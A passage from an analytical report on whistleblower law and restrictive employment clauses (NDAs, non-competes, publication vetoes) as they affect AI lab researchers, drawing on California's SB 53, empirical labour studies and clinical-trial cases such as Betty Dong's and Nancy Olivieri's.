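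Under SB 53, the employee may tell the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The developer may not enter into or enforce a contract that prevents such a report, or retaliate against her for making it. Her NDA therefore cannot stop her from reporting to the Attorney General. An exit agreement that took away her shares for such a report might also break the law, but this is arguable because SB 53 does not mention equity clawbacks or former employees.

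Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. They must tell the employee each month what they have done about the concern. Every quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. A court may issue a temporary order to protect her, and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees. These provisions give her much more than a breach-of-contract claim would in California.

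The fine for retaliation is still the general Labor Code's $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that $10,000 would deter a company with revenue above $500 million, though a lawsuit by the employee might.

Employees outside the covered group can still report violations of SB 53 under section 1102.5, which may prove more useful than the protection for catastrophic risks. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. If it promises in the framework to test every new model for biological risks and then skips a test, it has broken the law, and any employee with reasonable cause to believe this can report it. The state can also seek a penalty. SB 53 therefore gives some public safety promises legal force they would not have in a blog post. But the company still writes the framework and can promise less to avoid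 being bound.

### The dispute over the late amendments

Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late changes to the bill protected companies from many of the people best able to expose them. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that result in actual harm, and dropped a requirement for independent audits. The changes appeared in print only about a week before the committee's hearing on September 11, 2025.

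Winshell compares SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, which protect contractors and cover safety hazards that break no law. SB 1047, an earlier AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have covered contractors, advisers and board members. After the veto, an expert panel that Newsom convened recommended broader protections than the final SB 53 contains.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, maintained that he had based SB 53 on the panel's recommendations. He called it a balanced, "light touch" bill and said he had to weigh public safety against innovation. In November 2025 he said he had no plans to update it. His reasoning explains why he accepted a weaker bill, but not why a contractor who tests a model should have less protection than an employee doing the same work. A better argument for protecting only certain employees who report catastrophic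 risk is that, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, employees responsible for handling safety incidents are probably best placed to judge the danger, so their reports should be better informed.

The critics are right about contractors, but two of Winshell's points go further than the statute supports. SB 53 lets a covered employee report a foreseeable and material risk before anyone is hurt, although he writes that it protects people only after harm has occurred. The requirement of actual harm applies instead to most of the incidents that companies must report. He also reads a sentence about the "loss of value of equity" as preventing whistleblowers from recovering losses on their shares, but it more plausibly means that a fall in share prices does not count towards the $1 billion of property damage. The committee lists it among the exemptions from catastrophic risk.

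### Other states, Congress and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, relies on the state's existing whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, to protect AI employees. Section 740 covers reports to a supervisor or a public body about violations of law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It also protects former employees and some contractors, and it has no threshold of 50 victims. Illinois, which passed its own law on frontier AI in 2026, has had a similar standard in its general Whistleblower Act since January 2025. A safety researcher in either state may therefore be better protected by general employment law than she would be by California's AI-specific protection.

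Senator Chuck Grassley's proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would apply a similar standard nationwide and extend it to dangers to national security. Sayidali and colleagues call it the strongest of the federal proposals. It would also stop companies from requiring employees to agree in advance to take whistleblower disputes to private arbitration, out of public view. Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still working on in early December. The outlook is uncertain, since Republican senators blocked attempts in September to fast-track two other AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

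In the European Union, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act, with effect from August 2026. The directive protects contractors and former workers as well as employees, and no contract can waive its protections. A report must normally concern a breach of EU law, not merely a danger. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a release that would be lawful in California might be a breach in Europe. A whistleblower may go public if she has reported to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious.

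### An engineer who wants to call a journalist

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco tests models for biological risks at a large AI company. She believes the next model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The company has run every test in its published framework, described the results honestly and decided to release the model anyway. As far as she can tell, the company has not broken any law.

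SB 53 probably helps her, but Section 1102.5 does not, because she has no violation to report. Her job makes her a covered employee under SB 53, and a virus that could kill more than 50 people is a catastrophic risk. If she has reasonable cause for her belief, she can take her evidence to the Attorney General even if her NDA forbids it. But the Attorney General may not be able to do much with it, because the office has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has not broken the law.

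If the release goes ahead and she calls a journalist, the law doesn't protect the call, so the company can dismiss her for it and sue her for breaching her NDA. Her earlier report to the Attorney General may not save her job, because the company can argue that it would have dismissed her for the call alone. It would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, but the call makes that easier.

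Now suppose the company skipped one of the tests in its framework. Any employee could report this to the state under section 1102.5. If the engineer then left the company, an exit agreement could not forbid her to tell the journalist about the skipped test, provided a court accepted that skipping it was an unlawful act "in the workplace". She could not safely give the journalist the model's test results or design, because the company may still protect confidential information that does not involve the violation.

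With the original facts, in which the company follows its framework, her position depends heavily on where she works:

| Place | Can she report a lawful danger? | Does the law protect a call to a journalist? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, if she is a covered employee and the risk is catastrophic | No |
| New York or Illinois | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | No |
| United States, under Grassley's bill | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | No |
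| United Kingdom | Yes, if someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered | Sometimes |
| European Union | Only if she reasonably believes the release breaches EU law | Sometimes |

In London, a researcher who told a journalist about a danger would have a reasonable case if she had first warned her managers, they had done nothing, and she disclosed only what was needed to explain the danger. The company would probably argue that a small chance of a disaster does not make anyone "likely to be endangered". She could reply that people exposed to that chance are already in danger. She would have to decide whether to speak to the journalist without knowing which argument a tribunal would accept.

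### How often people use these laws

There is little evidence of how often employees at AI companies rely on these laws. The SEC's whistleblower programme does publish some figures, and it awarded more than $60 million to 48 whistleblowers in the 2025 financial year, according to Outten & Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Program Results for FY2025* (2026). But these awards went only to people whose reports succeeded, and SB 53 offers no such reward.

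From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an anonymised annual report on the disclosures from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The report need not cover concerns that employees raised only inside their companies or with federal authorities. It also will not count employees who read their NDAs, did not know about the exceptions and told no one.

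## What statistical studies and surveys show

Counts of disclosures miss people who stayed silent, but economists have used other methods to estimate how employment terms affect behaviour. They have compared job offers made to the same scientist, surveyed thousands of workers about their contracts, and tracked employee reviews after states changed their laws. Most of these studies measure what workers do or earn, few measure what companies do, and none took place at an AI lab.

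### What scientists give up to publish

Scientists who value publishing can be expected to accept lower pay from an employer that allows it. Comparing the salaries of different people is a poor test, because employers that allow publishing may also attract better scientists, who would earn more anywhere. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern avoided this problem by comparing offers made to the same person. He surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral post at a leading university or medical centre, and gathered data on 164 job offers made to 66 people, each of whom had received more than one.

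Stern recorded whether each employer allowed researchers to publish, how strongly it encouraged them to, and whether they could continue their postdoctoral projects. Science-oriented employers seemed to pay slightly more when he compared offers across people, though the difference was not statistically significant. These employers paid significantly less when he compared offers made to the same person. Williams's MIT lecture notes, *Scientific workforce* (2015), put the discount at about 20%, although Stern's estimate converts more exactly to 17%. Stern found a similar pattern after leaving out academic jobs.

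The biologists may have valued this freedom more than the discount suggests. In Stern's model, the wage is γβ₀ + γ(φβₛ − αₛ)SCI, where γ is the scientist's ability and SCI is 1 for a science-oriented firm and 0 for any other. A scientist of ability 1 is worth β₀ to an ordinary firm and β₀ + βₛ to a science-oriented one. At a science-oriented firm, her pay rises by φβₛ, the share of the extra value she can bargain for, and falls by αₛ, the amount she will give up for the scientific environment. The discount is the difference between the two, so it is smaller than αₛ if she gets any of the extra value.

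Suppose a researcher would earn $100,000 at an ordinary firm. At a science-oriented firm her work is worth $30,000 more, and she can bargain for half of that. If she values the environment there at $35,000, the firm pays her $100,000 + $15,000 − $35,000, or $80,000. An economist comparing the two offers would see a discount of $20,000, much less than the $35,000 value she places on the environment.

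Sixty-six biologists are a small sample, and science-oriented jobs may have had other attractions that Stern's questions didn't cover. Williams also points out that the scientists may have wanted publications mainly to impress later employers. A researcher with that motive might be more willing to give up publishing for a large enough bonus than one who believes the public needs her results.

Even having to pay researchers 20% more if it stopped them from publishing would not restrain a rich company much. For an AI lab with 100 researchers earning $500,000 each, the raise would cost $10 million a year, far less than a single large AI model, so a lab that thought secrecy would protect its lead could easily afford it.

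A publication right would restrain a lab more if its researchers refused to give it up at any price. Sauermann and Roach studied more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to enter the job market in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014). Some would not give up publishing at virtually any price, but more than a third of those most likely to look for jobs in industrial research would give it up for nothing.

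Candidates wanted more money to give up publishing if they sought recognition from their peers or wanted to contribute to society, and less if they cared more about money. Those who thought they had high ability, or who trained at top institutions, also wanted more. This last group was expensive to hire even when they could publish, so an employer could not hire them cheaply just by letting them publish.

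For *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept at hypothetical firms that differed only in their publication policies. Some seemed to see publishing as a burden. Because the jobs were hypothetical, the answers may be a poor guide to what the same people would do with two real offers. Still, the survey suggests that a company can keep its results secret without paying much for it by hiring people who don't mind, though it will struggle to recruit the best scientists.

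An AI lab could become more secretive without breaking any promises by honouring the publication rights of its existing researchers and hiring new ones who don't ask for them. As the lab loses the researchers who care most about publishing, fewer of those who remain would object to tighter rules.

Williams also describes a model by Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) of when a company would want to do this. They assume, based partly on Stern's results, that scientists will work for less if they can choose their own projects. In their example, a drug worth $10 billion must pass through ten stages of research, each with a 50% chance of success. At the start, the project is worth only about $10 million before costs, so savings on salaries matter and it makes sense to let scientists follow their interests. By the last stage it is worth $5 billion, and the savings are trivial compared with what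 the company would lose if a scientist switched to another problem.

The model is about whether research belongs in universities or companies, but applied inside an AI lab, it would predict that researchers lose freedom as their work gets closer to a valuable product. The DeepMind researchers who felt that Gemini was displacing open-ended science described something similar.

### Clauses that courts would not enforce

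The best evidence on terms that bind the worker concerns non-competes. They restrict where people work, not what they say, but like non-disparagement clauses, they can change behaviour even if the employer never goes to court.

In 2014, Starr, Prescott and Bishara surveyed 11,505 people in the American labour force about their contracts (*Noncompete Agreements in the U.S. Labor Force*, 2020). About 18% had a non-compete at the time, and 38% had agreed to one at some point. Only 10% of people with non-competes had negotiated over them. Non-competes were more common in well-paid, highly skilled jobs, and employers used them even in states where courts would not enforce them.

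*The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020) used the same survey to compare workers with and without non-competes. Workers with the clauses changed jobs less often, and those who moved were more likely to join a firm that did not compete with their old one. Both patterns also appeared in states that do not enforce non-competes. Workers with the clauses searched for jobs about as much as others and received about as many offers, but they often cited the non-compete as an important reason for turning down a competitor.

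In an earlier version of that paper, *Noncompetes and Employee Mobility* (2018), over 40% of employees said a non-compete had been a factor when they turned down an offer from a competitor. Employees who expected their employer to sue and a court to enforce the clause were nearly 60 percentage points more likely to turn down an offer because of it. Workers were equally likely to see their non-compete as a barrier regardless of how strictly their state actually enforced such clauses.

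Reminders seemed to matter even more. Workers whose employers had reminded them of the clause were 39 percentage points more likely to turn down an offer, and beliefs about the law explained much less once the analysis accounted for reminders.

The 39-point figure may overstate the effect of a reminder, because employers choose whom to remind and are more likely to remind someone they expect to leave for a competitor. The survey also relied on people's own explanations of their decisions. About two thirds of those who had ever signed a non-compete said it had never affected a decision about whether or where to move.

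In the survey, about 41% of signers with more than a bachelor's degree said a non-compete had influenced at least one of their moves, compared with about 30% of all signers. Highly educated people may simply get more offers from competitors, but their education evidently did not free them from the clauses. The survey therefore gives little support to the idea that AI researchers will recognize an unenforceable clause because they are highly educated and some can afford good lawyers.

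Many workers are wrong about whether non-competes are enforceable in their state. Daniel Barnhizer, reviewing later research by two of the same researchers for the legal website Jotwell, reports that about 75% of employees in states that enforce non-competes believed they were enforceable, as did about 70% in states that do not enforce them.

Employees can believe for years that an unenforceable non-compete is enforceable. Those with this mistaken belief put less effort into looking for jobs at competitors, where they might have learned the truth. Employers had a reason not to correct them. Among otherwise similar employees with offers from competitors, 71% of those with unenforceable non-competes were reminded of the clause, compared with about a third of the others.

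*Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (Prescott and Starr, 2024) describes an experiment that told employees whether their non-compete was enforceable. The information changed what they believed and what they expected to do, but an unenforceable non-compete remained a factor in whether they would take a new job. Some may have felt bound by a promise or worried about their reputation, and even a lawsuit that the employer is sure to lose can be expensive to defend. The experiment measured what people planned to do, so it can't show how many would have followed through.

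California's rule that employers must tell departing employees they may consult a lawyer about an exit agreement should therefore help somewhat, but it will probably not bring people's behaviour into line with the law.

### A randomised test

Surveys don't rule out that people who sign non-competes differ from people who don't. Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026), in *Clause and Effect*, dealt with this by assigning the clauses at random. They worked with a finance company, Firm A, that made freelance recruiters about 14,000 offers to screen résumés for one of its vacancies, for at most one hour's pay. The job gave recruiters access to confidential information about candidates and pay.

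Firm A gave some recruiters a contract without a non-compete. Others received a contract with the clause on page seven, where companies usually put it. For a third group, the clause was hard to miss because it appeared in the first message and on the first page of the contract, and needed an extra signature. Every contract included an NDA. Later, a competitor, Firm B, offered the recruiters work and gave them a chance to reveal Firm A's secrets.

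| | Clause on page seven | Prominent clause |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on accepting Firm A's job | None detected | 15% less likely |
| Rise in moves to Firm B without the clause | 52% | 36% |
| Rise in earnings from both firms without the clause | 12% | 17% |

Making the non-compete prominent discouraged as many recruiters as cutting the pay by $12 an hour. But when the clause was on page seven, half of those who opened the contract spent 2.6 seconds or less on that page. Offering higher pay did not make people more willing to accept a non-compete. These findings count against the theory that employers pay workers fairly for accepting restrictive terms, since people cannot bargain over a clause they have not noticed.

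The non-compete had no detectable effect on moves to Firm B until Firm A sent an exit message reminding recruiters of their obligations. After that, recruiters with the clause moved to Firm B less often than those without it. They were deterred even though Firm A had agreed, as part of the study's design, never to enforce the clauses. The difference also appeared in states where the clause would have been unenforceable.

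Removing the non-compete did not lead to more leaks. Cowgill and his co-authors could see whether recruiters passed identifiable Firm A material to Firm B, and they ruled out even a small increase. Apparently, either the NDA was enough to prevent leaks or few recruiters wanted to leak.

In the last stage, Firm A again chose recruiters at random, this time to release from their non-competes several months early. Those recruiters were 20% more likely to apply for a job at a competitor than those still waiting for release.

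The experiment is stronger evidence of cause and effect than any of the surveys, but the jobs were very different from those at an AI lab. An hour of screening résumés creates little loyalty, and the secrets involved are worth far less than the design of an advanced model. Recruiters who defied the clause also did not risk losing years of earned shares. The experiment does show that a company can deter people with just a clause that few of them read and a message when they leave. Cowgill and colleagues think the same combination of inattention and uncertainty may apply to NDAs.

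### What workers say once the law changes

Non-competes affect where people work, but the public has more reason to worry about clauses that stop them from speaking. The effects of those clauses are hard to measure because researchers can't easily observe what someone decided not to say. In *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2026) instead used changes in state law to study millions of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers, usually anonymously. California and New Jersey in 2019, and Illinois in 2020, stopped employers from using NDAs and similar contracts to hide certain kinds of unlawful conduct. California's law was the forerunner of the rule that SB 331 later extended to exit agreements.

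Ratings could have fallen in those states for many reasons, so a 2022 draft, *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, also compares industries. If NDAs had been hiding bad news, the laws should have had a larger effect in industries that used NDAs heavily. About 41% of construction workers have an NDA, compared with 70% of people in professional, scientific and technical services.

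Suppose that after California's law took effect, average ratings fell by 0.20 points in industries with many NDAs and by 0.05 in industries with few, a difference of 0.15. If the same difference was 0.03 in states that had not changed their laws, the estimated effect of California's law would be the remaining 0.12 points.

The average rating fell by about 6%, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). Most of the drop was at companies that already had low ratings. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%. Reviewers wrote about 8% more under "Cons" and no more under "Pros", which suggests they had been holding back criticism in particular. They also became more likely to give details about themselves, such as their job title, that make a review more credible to readers.

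The draft argues that people were reporting more misconduct, not experiencing more of it. It also reports signs of an increase in complaints to two federal agencies, which handle discrimination and workplace safety. But the laws were probably not the only cause. News coverage of NDAs peaked around the time the laws passed, and the draft attributes 20% to 30% of the main effects to that publicity. Ratings had also dropped temporarily after the scandal over the film producer Harvey Weinstein, more than a year before the laws took effect.

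The study groups NDAs with non-disparagement clauses because employers often combine the two in one document, so it can't show which had been keeping people quiet. California's law explicitly mentions non-disparagement agreements. All three laws still let companies protect trade secrets, so the extra criticism did not require anyone to reveal one.

One case in the draft shows how an NDA can silence someone even if the company does nothing. Pariss Athena, a Black woman who had interned at a large technology company, talked on a podcast about the racism she had experienced there. Almost as soon as the episode came out, she asked the host to take it down because she had remembered her NDA and feared retaliation.

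### Whether companies behave better

Employees spoke more freely after these laws, but their employers did not necessarily change anything. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on company conduct. It covers 13 states that limited NDAs between 2018 and 2020, a broader group that includes states whose laws dealt mainly with sexual harassment.

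The study compared different sites of the same company. If a retailer has one warehouse in a state that limited NDAs and another in a state that didn't, both have the same owners, the same finances and largely the same policies, so a difference that appears between them after the law changes is more likely to come from the law. In one test, on how quickly employers filled vacancies, the study also limited the comparison to sites in neighbouring counties on either side of a state border.

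Working conditions, measured by injuries, violations of safety and employment rules, and total hours worked, among other measures, improved at sites in states that had passed laws limiting NDAs. These sites also filled vacancies faster and kept more of their staff. Companies affected by the laws became more profitable, but this result is weaker because the study had no profit figures for individual sites.

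The paper is an early draft, and its findings have other possible explanations. States that limited NDAs may have strengthened other protections for workers at about the same time. The study period also extends into the Covid-19 pandemic, which changed injuries, working hours and hiring, and affected some states more than others. A comparison within one company does not remove these differences between states.

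The link between a harassment law and fewer injuries is also not obvious. The authors argue that when employers can hide bad conditions, job seekers stop treating a lack of complaints as a sign of good conditions, so even a good employer gains little by improving. Once people can speak, better conditions help a company recruit. Regulators may also contribute to the effect. *Building Human Capital*, a paper on the same subject, cites research by Cheng and colleagues (2025), who found that whistleblowers prompted substantially more safety inspections after states limited NDAs.

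Less encouragingly, Koenraadt and colleagues (2025), cited by deHaan and colleagues, found that employers did not improve safety after workers criticised it on Glassdoor. Inspections prompted by whistleblowers became less common, perhaps because some people posted a review instead of contacting the regulator. Dube and Zhu (2021) had found that negative reviews put pressure on companies to treat employees better, at least as measured by ratings of their social responsibility. These results suggest that public criticism alone does not reliably change a company, and that it may matter a good deal whether a regulator also hears the complaint.

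The paper also offers a reason why companies rarely give up restrictive clauses on their own. When one company does so, its employees can voice criticism they had kept to themselves, while its competitors' faults stay hidden. Job seekers may not know that it dropped the clause. If every company has to drop it, none of them looks worse for being more open. Going unnoticed may be less of a problem for a famous AI lab, because newspapers report changes to its contracts and the researchers it wants to hire read about them.

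### How far the findings apply to AI labs

The evidence is strongest that clauses affect people's behaviour even when nobody enforces them, a point companies often dispute. Workers obeyed non-competes that courts would have thrown out, and recruiters obeyed ones that the company had secretly agreed never to use. Some former DeepMind employees will therefore probably stay silent as long as their contracts ban criticism, even though an executive has said that Google does not apply the ban to them. OpenAI did better in 2024 when it released people from their clauses and wrote to them individually. The recruiters whom Firm A released early did change their behaviour, although their clause concerned jobs and not speech.

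The reminders are also relevant to exit papers. A researcher who signs a stack of documents on her first day may hardly notice a clause about criticism. If the company shows it to her again as she leaves, she sees it just when she is deciding what to say in public. A reminder can raise her estimate of the risk, and so her expected loss, even if the company does not intend to punish her.

The non-compete studies cannot show how much stronger the effect becomes when the company can also cancel a researcher's shares. Most workers in these studies risked a lawsuit or a lost opportunity, not most of their wealth. A larger threat probably has at least as large an effect, but nobody can calculate its size from an experiment with freelance recruiters.

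The evidence on publication rights, by contrast, suggests that employment terms restrain companies only weakly. Scientists value the right to publish, but many in industry would give it up for little or no extra pay, and AI companies have a lot of money. A few researchers who would not give it up for any amount could still matter if the company can't replace them.

It is harder to predict whether freer speech would make AI labs safer. The state laws let workers talk about unlawful conduct, and regulators could inspect a warehouse and fine its owner. A researcher's warning about a lawful but dangerous model may reach no official who can stop its release. Job seekers also react to bad working conditions because they would suffer from them personally, but a candidate who hears that a lab is reckless may still join for the money or the computing power. But AI labs depend on a small group of people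 who talk to each other constantly, and some would refuse to work for a lab with a bad safety record.

A lab could test, at little expense, how non-disparagement clauses affect what former employees say publicly. It could send half of them a plain written release from the clauses now and the other half the same release in six months, and have an outside researcher count how many in each group publicly criticise the company in the meantime. To find out whether the criticism changed the lab's decisions, the researcher would also need access to internal records.

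## What university contracts with industry allow sponsors to block

Drug trials are one of the few settings where outsiders can compare what a sponsor had the power to block with what researchers later published. A company that pays a university to test a drug usually states its rights in the trial protocol, the plan for the study, and ethics committees keep copies. Professors who run these trials are better protected than most AI researchers because their main employer is a university, not the company whose product they are testing. If sponsors can still block their papers, a company's own employees should expect even less freedom to publish.

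### What medical schools sign

Mello, Clarridge and Studdert (2005), in *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry*, surveyed the administrators who negotiate these contracts at American medical schools. They approached 122 schools and 107 took part. More than 85% of the administrators said they would refuse a clause that let the sponsor revise the manuscript or decide whether the results should appear. They disagreed much more about quieter forms of control:

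| Term | Would accept | Would refuse | Unsure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sponsor drafts the manuscript | 50% | 40% | 11% |
| Sponsor inserts its own statistical analyses | 24% | 47% | 29% |
| Sponsor bars researchers from sharing data after the trial | 41% | 34% | 24% |

A sponsor that writes the first draft may not need a veto. Seventeen percent of administrators also reported at least one dispute in the previous year, after signing, over access to or control of data.

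These answers describe what administrators thought they would sign. In *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials*, Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006) examined the protocols of 44 industry-initiated trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. Forty of them restricted publication. In 22, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the resulting papers mentioned the restrictions.

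The largest audit, *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016), examined 647 protocols with industry involvement that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned a publication agreement, and 393 of those (86%) gave the company a right to disapprove or at least review papers. Only 39 (9%) placed no constraints on the researchers.

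The 86% figure combines vetoes and review rights, so companies could not necessarily veto 86% of papers. Kasenda and colleagues had planned to count the two separately, but the wording of many protocols was too ambiguous. This ambiguity is also a problem for researchers, who may not know which one they have agreed to until the company objects.

In trials with an industry sponsor, 3% of the agreements left researchers unconstrained, compared with 64% in trials where the investigators were formally in charge and a company only helped with money, drugs or logistics.

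Readers of the published papers rarely learned any of this. The auditors could read the agreements for 268 published trials, and 197 of the papers did not mention the agreement. In 25 papers, the authors' statement suggested that they had been free to publish, but the protocol contained a restriction in 18 of those cases.

The audit's counts also allow a rough test of whether the restrictions kept results out of journals. By April 2013, 240 of the 393 trials with restrictive agreements (61%) had appeared in a journal, compared with 28 of the 39 unrestricted ones (72%). The gap is in the expected direction, but with only 39 unrestricted trials it could easily be due to chance. Investigators also ran most of those 39 trials, and they may be keener to publish.

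A veto can distort the evidence even if companies rarely use it, as long as they use it selectively. Suppose 100 trials produce 50 favourable and 50 unfavourable results, and sponsors can block half of each. If they block 25 unfavourable results and no favourable ones, 75 trials are published and 50 of them, or 67%, are favourable. A doctor reading the journals would see twice as many favourable results as unfavourable ones, although the trials were evenly split.

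Researchers may not know what they have signed. *Investigator experiences with financial conflicts of interest in clinical trials* reports on 376 investigators who had signed contracts for industry trials; 56% said that all the contracts had restrictive confidentiality clauses, and another 19% were not sure. Universities look less closely at the private consulting contracts that professors sign with companies. *Beyond financial conflicts of interest* reports interviews with administrators at 118 American schools of medicine and public health. Only 36% of the schools required staff to submit at least some of these contracts for review.

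### Betty Dong and Boots

Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), had a contract that let her sponsor veto any release of her data. In the late 1980s Flint Laboratories, which became part of the drug company Boots, paid her team about $250,000 to compare its thyroid drug Synthroid with three competing versions of the same hormone, hoping to show that Synthroid was better. The contract said her data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent".

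By the end of 1990 the team had found that the four products were bioequivalent, meaning they delivered nearly the same amount of hormone to the blood at nearly the same rate. The finding threatened Boots, whose Synthroid dominated an American market worth about $600 million a year. Dong's team estimated that switching to the cheaper products could save $356 million of that.

Boots spent the next few years complaining to UCSF about how Dong had selected patients, whether they had taken their pills, how reliable the blood tests were and how she had analysed the results. The university investigated and found only minor problems. Dong sent the paper to the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA), which accepted it after review by five experts and planned to print it in January 1995.

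Boots then invoked the contract and threatened to sue. The university had supported Dong against the scientific complaints, but its lawyers told her and her co-authors they would have to defend themselves in court without its help. Dong withdrew the paper days before it was due to appear. A Boots scientist, Gilbert Mayor, soon published his own analysis of her data and reached the opposite conclusion.

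Part of the scientific objection is reasonable, because thyroid drugs are hard to compare when the body makes the same hormone. In a 2004 study funded by Abbott, which by then owned Synthroid, Blakesley and colleagues gave healthy volunteers different doses. Without a correction for the volunteers' own hormone, the usual test failed to distinguish doses that differed by a quarter or more. Dong's patients had underactive thyroids and made much less of the hormone, so the problem applied less directly to her study. In any case, Boots could have published a response.

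Knoll, which had bought the business from Boots, dropped its opposition only after the Wall Street Journal reported the story in April 1996 and the Food and Drug Administration, the American drug regulator, objected to how the company was promoting Synthroid. JAMA published the study in April 1997, more than six years after Dong had finished it. No court ever ruled on the clause, because the threat of a lawsuit was enough to hold up publication once the university had left Dong to face it alone.

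### Nancy Olivieri and Apotex

Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children and the University of Toronto, broke a contract that was weaker than Dong's. She was testing deferiprone, a pill that removes some of the iron that builds up in thalassaemia patients from their regular blood transfusions. The standard treatment, deferoxamine, had to be infused under the skin for hours at a time, so an effective pill would have been a great relief to patients.

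The Canadian drug company Apotex supported Olivieri's trials. Her 1993 contract required her to keep trial information secret during the study and for one year afterwards unless Apotex agreed to its release. The contract made an exception for disclosure to regulators but not to patients.

In 1996 Olivieri concluded that deferiprone was losing its effect in some patients. She told the hospital's research ethics board, which instructed her to inform the patients. In May Apotex ended the Toronto trials and threatened her with legal action if she told anyone about the risk. She told the patients anyway, and later reported a second danger, that the drug might worsen liver scarring. Her 1998 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* found that the scarring had progressed in 5 of 14 patients taking deferiprone and in none of 12 taking deferoxamine.

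Apotex argued that she had misread the data and that her findings did not justify alarming patients. Because the groups were so small, this argument had some merit. In 2002 Wanless and colleagues, some of whom worked for Apotex, examined liver samples from 56 patients who had taken the drug for several years and found no progressive scarring. European regulators approved deferiprone in 1999 for patients who could not use the standard treatment, and American regulators followed in 2011. None of this settles whether Apotex should have been able to keep her from warning people who were taking the drug in 1996 and had to decide whether to continue before anyone knew who was right.

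The university asked Apotex to stop threatening Olivieri but did little else. At the time, it was discussing a donation of about $20 million from the company. In 1999 the university's president lobbied the Canadian government on drug-patent rules that mattered to Apotex, and he later apologised for doing so. The hospital removed Olivieri as head of its programme for inherited blood disorders in January 1999, then restored her authority within weeks after prominent foreign scientists intervened.

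A 2001 inquiry report by Thompson, Baird and Downie for the Canadian Association of University Teachers found that neither institution had given Olivieri effective support. The same year, the University of Toronto and its teaching hospitals changed their rules so that sponsors could no longer stop researchers from telling patients about risks. Legal disputes between Olivieri and Apotex went on for more than a decade after the trials ended.

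In both cases the company had power because a lawsuit would be expensive and the university was reluctant to share the expense. Dong stayed silent for two years under a clause that a court might well have rejected, much as employees obey non-competes that no judge would enforce. Olivieri's clause was narrower, but she spoke mainly because she was willing to accept the consequences. The new rules protected later researchers in Toronto more than her defiance could, because a company can't threaten researchers with a clause that their contracts aren't allowed to contain.

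### The journal editors' rule

In September 2001 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included the editors of JAMA, the *Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, tried to strengthen universities' bargaining position with sponsors. The committee announced that its members would not consider papers from studies in which the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. Companies want favourable results in famous journals because doctors read them. A university could now tell a sponsor that a veto would keep the trial's results out of those journals, even if they were favourable.

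Soon afterwards, Schulman and colleagues (2002) interviewed officials at 108 American medical schools and found that contracts fell far short of this standard. The schools rarely secured their researchers' access to the data or right to publish. Several officials attributed this to feeling powerless in negotiations, according to *Concerned Journals, Editors And ICMJE*, a 2007 commentary. One said that some institutions might get better terms, but hers was "just a small medical school".

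A few years later, most administrators surveyed by Mello and her co-authors said they would refuse an outright veto. This may mean the rule had some effect on negotiations. But the two surveys asked different questions, and administrators who knew about the rule had a reason to give the approved answer.

The protocols show no improvement. Gøtzsche's team checked another 44 Danish trials from 2004, three years after the announcement, and found constraints in 41 of them (93%), slightly more than in the 1990s. A later Danish study, *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (2021), found much the same in a newer sample. It also found that none of the trials' volunteers had been told that the sponsor could restrict publication. "Constraints" is a broad category, so some contracts may have become milder without changing the count. Still, the count should have fallen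 if the rule had worked as the editors hoped.

The most likely reason is that editors could not see the contracts. They relied on authors' statements, but Kasenda and colleagues found that most papers had no statement about publication rights and some had a misleading one. The editors had more success with a rule they could check in a minute. In 2004 they announced that they would publish new trials only if the researchers had entered them in a public registry at the start. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) found that the number of trials in the main American registry rose by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714, between May and October 2005, around the rule's deadline.

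Journal editors have little leverage over AI companies, which can post a paper on their own websites and reach most of the people they want to reach. A rule about contracts would therefore need someone else to enforce it, such as a university, a funder or a regulator with the right to read the contracts.

### Meta's election study

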